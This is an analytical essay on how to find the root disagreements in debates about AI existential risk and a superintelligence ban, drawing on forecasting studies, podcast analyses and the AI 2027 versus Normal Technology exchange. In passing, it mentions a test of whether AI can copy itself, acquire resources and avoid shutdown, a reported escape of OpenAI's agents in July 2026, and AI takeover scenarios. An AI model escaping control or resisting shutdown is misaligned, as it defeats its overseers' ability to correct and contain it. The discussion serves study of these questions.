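Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, complains that critics often make this mistake. He distinguishes three claims: that the book's arguments are sound, that its title is true and that its policy is right. He says critics reject the second and third mainly because they reject the first. He is right to separate the claims, but goes too far in saying that the title would remain true even if more than 95 per cent of the book's specific arguments were incorrect. That depends on which arguments survive. If the book described ten separate dangers that could each kill everyone, the one left after refuting the other nine could still support the title. But if the only good argument left was that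 a superintelligence could defeat humanity, we would still need an argument that it would try to.

Kendiukhov makes the opposite mistake. He says that supporters of shutting AI development down don't need a 99 per cent chance of doom, only a non-negligible chance and astronomical stakes. Those premises leave out everything about the ban itself. Suppose AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and enforcing a ban would have a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that killed everyone. Both of his premises would be true, but governments ought not to impose the ban. When people call a shutdown unrealistic, he replies that feasibility and desirability are different. That is true, but an argument that governments ought to impose a ban has to show that the ban is both feasible and desirable.

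Some people who take the danger seriously do not support a ban, for reasons like these. The forum reviewer considers even a 2.6 per cent risk appalling, but wants more research on alignment and rejects the view that everything except a ban is futile. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for confronting superintelligence, but asked for "a more measured approach".

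## Finding the premise on which two sides disagree

Two people arguing about whether to ban superintelligence may disagree about many things, including how soon it will arrive, whether safety tests work and what other countries would do. Some of these disagreements may depend on others. For example, a couple may argue about a car, a school and a holiday only because they disagree about how much they can afford to spend. A *root disagreement* is one that would remain even if the two parties settled all their others.

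### A procedure for finding root disagreements

1. *Write both arguments in standard form and in the same terms*, including the premises that each side left unstated.
2. *Mark the premises that both sides accept.*
3. *Find pairs of premises that cannot both be true.* "AI will destroy many jobs" and "AI will create many jobs" sound opposed, but one person could believe both.
4. *Ask of each pair whether settling it would dissolve the others.* The disagreements that would survive even if the two sides settled everything else are the roots.
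5. *Check that the list is complete.* If the two sides could agree about every root and still reach different conclusions, a premise is missing.

A supporter of the bill requiring government approval before a company releases an advanced AI model says that the models help amateurs make biological weapons and that the bill would greatly reduce this danger. An opponent denies both claims. If she thinks the bill would achieve nothing only because there is no danger to reduce, settling whether the models help amateurs would settle both disagreements. But if she also thinks that amateurs would switch to foreign models, the disagreement about the bill would remain even after they settled that question. People therefore have to ask for each other's reasons to find the underlying disagreements.

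Sometimes no single pair of premises conflicts. Suppose the supporter argues that the bill would save lives and that Congress ought to pass any law that saves lives. The opponent argues that the bill would restrict what people publish and that Congress ought never to pass a law that does that. Any two of these premises could be true together, but all four could not. When two valid arguments have conclusions that cannot both be true, at least one of their premises must be false, so each side has to reject a premise of the other's argument. The quickest way to find the disagreement is to ask each side which premise it rejects. The supporter will probably say that saving lives can justify some restrictions on publishing, in which case the two sides disagree about a principle of action.

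The kind of root disagreement determines what to do next.

| Kind | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Do today's models help amateurs to make weapons more than a search engine does? | Data, for example from a trial that gives a model to some amateurs and not to others |
| Forecast | Will AI improve gradually? | Naming in advance the signs that each side expects, then waiting |
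| Causal claim | Can well-behaved AI systems stop rogue ones? | A test on weaker systems whose terms both sides accept beforehand |
| Definition | Does a friendship with a chatbot count as a relationship? | An agreed definition, or a separate word for each meaning |
| Evaluation | Would an AI civilisation be as valuable as a human one? | Comparing judgements about similar cases, then negotiation |
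| Principle of action | How large a risk may a company impose on people without their consent? | Trying the principle on other cases, then negotiation or a vote |

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues had language models apply a similar procedure to pairs of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. One pair was Yann LeCun, who concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven conflicts between the two guests' premises and classified three of them as roots.

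| Subject | LeCun | Yampolskiy | Kind | Root? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path of development | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | AI will keep improving, modify itself and meet malicious people | Forecast | Yes |
| Rogue AI | Good AI systems can be used against rogue ones | An existential disaster allows no second chance | Causal | Yes |
| Lessons of history | Countermeasures have followed every breakthrough | An existential disaster allows no second chance | Fact | Yes |
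| Guardrails | Developers can add them step by step, starting with AI as clever as a cat | Permanent safety requires software without a single bug for a century or more | Causal | No |
| Obedience | Designers can build in rules such as "obey humans" | No method of checking software reaches certainty | Fact | No |
| Better AI | More useful systems are also easier to control | AI that modifies itself can store parts of its code elsewhere | Causal | No |
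| Analogy | Jet engines became safer over decades of fine-tuning | Permanent safety is like perpetual motion | Causal | No |

According to the models, the last four conflicts would disappear if the two men agreed about the path of development. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the men disagree about three researchable questions and not about values, since both consider human extinction unacceptable.

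The analysis makes the dispute much easier to follow, but some of the classifications are doubtful. Yampolskiy's claim that there is no second chance appears in two of the three roots, so giving it up might resolve both. The conflict about obedience, however, looks like a root. Even if Yampolskiy accepted that AI will improve gradually, he could still say that no method of checking software reaches certainty.

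The final step of the procedure also reveals a missing premise. LeCun could accept that nobody can guarantee permanent safety and still call the risk manageable, just as the risk of flying is manageable even though airlines can't guarantee that no plane will ever crash. To get from "no guarantee" to "not manageable", Yampolskiy needs a premise about how small a chance of extinction people ought to accept. Both men find extinction unacceptable, but they might not agree about whether to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of it. So they may disagree about a principle of action that isn't in the table.

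### What the podcast guests disagreed about

Koçak and colleagues covered nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. Speakers left premises unstated for most of their conclusions, so the models also had to infer those premises.

On existential risk, the models compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. They judged that the two conclusions could not both be true in 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs. The table shows the average share of each kind of premise in the root disagreements, next to its share among the premises that the speakers used. Definitions account for most of the remainder.

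| Kind | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluation | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests therefore cited present facts more than anything else, but seldom disagreed about them. Forecasts caused a disproportionately large share of the disagreements. On jobs, forecasts accounted for 47.8 per cent of the root disagreements, mainly because guests disagreed about whether new work will replace the old as it did after earlier inventions.

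In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, only about a quarter of the opposing pairs actually conflicted, which suggests that many optimists and pessimists were talking about different things. Causal claims were still the most common root of disagreement, at 42.3 per cent, but evaluations accounted for about a third, and both evaluations and definitions were more common than expected. With only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, however, this excess could be due to chance.

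Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, told Fridman that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he worried about the growing role of AI in relationships because he considers real human contact preferable. More data on loneliness would not resolve that worry. The models may nonetheless have been wrong to treat these conclusions as incompatible. Someone can believe that painkillers relieve pain and still worry that people take too many. Kuyda could agree that a human friend is better than a chatbot and say that a chatbot is better than nobody. Before negotiating over values, she and Huberman would need to find out whether they were making the same comparison.

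The study's percentages could be quite different for a parliament or a church. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. However, they compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, not with the full interviews, and they did not check how the models identified the roots. To identify a root, a model had to predict whether settling one disagreement between two people would make another disappear, and nobody asked the people themselves whether it would.

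The choice of subject matters even more, because most of the conclusions were about what AI will do, not what governments should do, so the speakers had little reason to mention principles of action. The finding that people mainly disagree about causes and forecasts might not hold for arguments about a ban. In the study's comparison of Sam Altman and Ray Dalio, which touched on policy, two of the four roots were evaluative.

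Disagreements about what counts as good evidence also have no separate place among the five kinds of premise, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that warnings of existential risk make no testable predictions and are therefore speculation, not science. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky could agree about every observation and still disagree about whether a theoretical argument should alarm anyone.

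### Eight weeks of argument

An adversarial collaboration is a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on one held in April and May 2023. Its 22 participants disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts recommended by people at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or in the wider effective altruism movement.

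Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

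Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The definition partly explains the low figures. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its output below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and productive would not count, though Carlsmith would call it an existential catastrophe. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance of an AI takeover.

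The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, they expected the answer to narrow the gap for a typical pair only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent. One reason may be that the same answer would move both groups in the same direction. If METR found such abilities, both the sceptics and those already worried would worry more.

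According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people who disagree a lot probably won't find one question that would do much more to resolve their disagreement, because if it existed they would already disagree less. The most important questions for participants concerned about AI risk were mainly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that actually seek power. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is closer to the evidence the sceptics asked for than any theoretical argument is, though those agents weren't seeking power for its own sake.

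The larger disagreements concerned what would happen after 2030. Both groups thought that AI would very probably surpass people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental tasks by 2100 (the medians were 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned). But they disagreed about four later steps:

- how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
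- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450.

The groups' estimates were closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including very low human well-being and the loss of half the population. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of at least one such outcome, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about timing, as the groups still disagreed sharply about this century. The concerned group put most of its 40 per cent before 2100, whereas only about two percentage points of the sceptics' 30 per cent would fall in that period if spread evenly over the thousand years.

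The two groups began their forecasts from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments in general or only about AI. That is a fair test, because someone who accepts a long argument about AI but would dismiss an equally good one about the economy should be able to explain the difference.

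Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent evidence that disputes about AI risk are not mainly moral. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the participants were trying to explain a gap between two forecasts, and values affect how likely extinction is only through what people do about it. A project that asked whether governments should ban superintelligence might have found different sources of disagreement.

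The difference between the forecasts may matter less to policy than its size suggests. One sceptic saw no reason to respond differently to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity would die, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Whether this is right depends on the policy. Suppose a safety rule would remove the whole risk of extinction but reduce the value of a good future by 0.05 per cent. Someone who maximises expected value should support the rule whether they put the risk at 0.12 or 20 per cent. If a ban would also remove the whole risk but reduce that value by 5 per cent, they should support it only at the higher estimate. Before spending eight weeks on a root disagreement, people should check whether settling it would change what they recommend.

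### What later surveys found

By 2026, experts and superforecasters agreed on much about AI's future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave a median probability of 80 per cent that most members of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The two groups' forecasts of AI's importance by 2040 were also nearly the same.

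A premise that both sides accept can still be false, and they are unlikely to notice because neither has a reason to question it. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-term forecasts from an earlier tournament, it found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well and that both had underestimated AI progress.

The institute also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Two people who give those figures might therefore disagree only about the pace of progress. But pace changed the median fivefold, while the medians in the 2023 collaboration ended more than 160 times apart. The definitions of catastrophe differ,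 so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that pace alone could not explain the earlier gap. Forecasters in the 2026 survey still disagreed about whether early disasters would prompt governments to act in time, much as the participants in 2023 had disagreed about society's response.

Economists also disagree more about AI's effects than about its pace. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that most of the variation in experts' forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive. Even if they agreed on when it would arrive, most of that disagreement would therefore remain.

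The same survey shows that a dispute over policy may not stem from different forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists gave a 61 per cent chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, and the public gave 59 per cent. But 57.1 per cent of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7 per cent of economists. The groups may disagree about what a job guarantee would do, about how much security matters compared with growth, or about both, but the survey's percentages don't show which.

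### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on the forecast

In April 2025, two widely read essays presented very different futures. In *AI 2027*, AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and predicts that AI's effects will spread gradually, however quickly the technology improves.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "AI as normal technology" to describe AI, predict its effects and prescribe how to treat it. In a later guide to their essay, they call the view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Readers should assess these claims separately, because they call for different evidence and someone could accept one without the others. For example, a person might agree that today's AI is a normal technology but expect that future AI won't be. The prescription also needs a principle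 about how to act. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing to adapt to harms that nobody can foresee instead of trying to prevent every one. That makes sense for harms from which society can recover, which do not include extinction.

The two sides don't even agree about which disagreement is fundamental. Scott Alexander, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, thinks much depends on whether AI will learn to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed this in their essay, because they think that obstacles in the outside world would prevent superintelligence even if AI could improve its own design. In standard form, Alexander's side needs something like these two premises:

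1. AI will automate AI research.
2. If AI automates AI research, superintelligence will soon follow.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that line 1 will come true soon, but they also reject line 2, so settling line 1 would not settle the dispute. It could still matter, because they admit that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

At a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. This led to their joint essay in Asterisk that November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They still disagreed greatly about the longer term. The three contributors from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people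 to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years.

Yet both sides wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and no autonomous AI in control of critical systems. One side might argue that governments should require audits because AI will cause unforeseen harms as it spreads and audits will help people notice them early. The other might argue for the same requirement because a company could secretly develop AI that rapidly improves itself and audits would help reveal it. Someone who rejected one of these risk claims could still accept the policy because of the other.

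Two sides can support the same policy but disagree about its terms. The joint essay doesn't say what should happen when a system fails its audit. The contributors from *AI 2027* expect that methods of controlling AI without aligning it will fail as AI becomes superhuman, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor don't think such control is particularly hard. After a failed audit, the former might want to stop development and the latter to add better monitoring.

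Narayanan and Kapoor consider shared policies more important than shared beliefs, and argue that if people can't achieve even the easy measures, there is little hope for radical ones. This is a good reason to start with measures that both sides accept, such as audits, but not to stop there, because those measures may be too weak if the more alarming forecast is right.

### Whether writing out premises helps people reason

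All this takes effort, so it matters whether practice at writing out premises makes people better at judging arguments. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence. It studied a 12-week university seminar in which students used software to diagram the arguments in philosophy papers. These diagrams contain the same information as standard form, but use lines to show which claims support which. The students met weekly, did exercises and received individual feedback.

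The students took logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, before and after the course. They improved by about 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group, enough to lift an average student above roughly three quarters of that group. That is a large effect for a course in reasoning. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) describes a review of hundreds of studies in which teaching critical thinking had an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations without random assignment and 0.30 with it.

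Cullen and colleagues didn't assign students at random either, so those who took the seminar may have been keener to improve. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull, in *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study*, reanalysed the data by comparing students with similar characteristics, and their results supported the original conclusion. This helps, but such methods can correct only for measured differences, and keenness is hard to measure. The seminar also combined diagrams with weekly practice and personal feedback, and students given as much feedback on ordinary essays might have improved too.

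Later research has not settled the question, and strong evidence on argument diagrams remains scarce. *One intervention, several benefits* (2024), a study of an online course for trainee teachers, states that earlier work offers little guidance on how to design such teaching. A large randomised trial could compare students who draw diagrams, write numbered premises or write essays, with equal feedback for all three groups.

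Better scores on a law school test would not show that people handle political disputes better. In *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma suggest that ordinary prose may contribute to polarisation because people are bad at finding the argument in it and fall back on rules of thumb that are open to bias. This is plausible, but a clear diagram could also help people find faults in an opponent's argument while they overlook the faults in their own.

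Understanding an opponent's premises does not guarantee agreement either, as the 2023 collaboration showed. Collaborations between scientists have had more success. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of participants said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and about 41 per cent said it was complicated. One participant had learned when a collaborator's intuition was right and when their own was. Those scientists could test the disputed point by experiment, which people who disagree about superintelligence cannot yet do.
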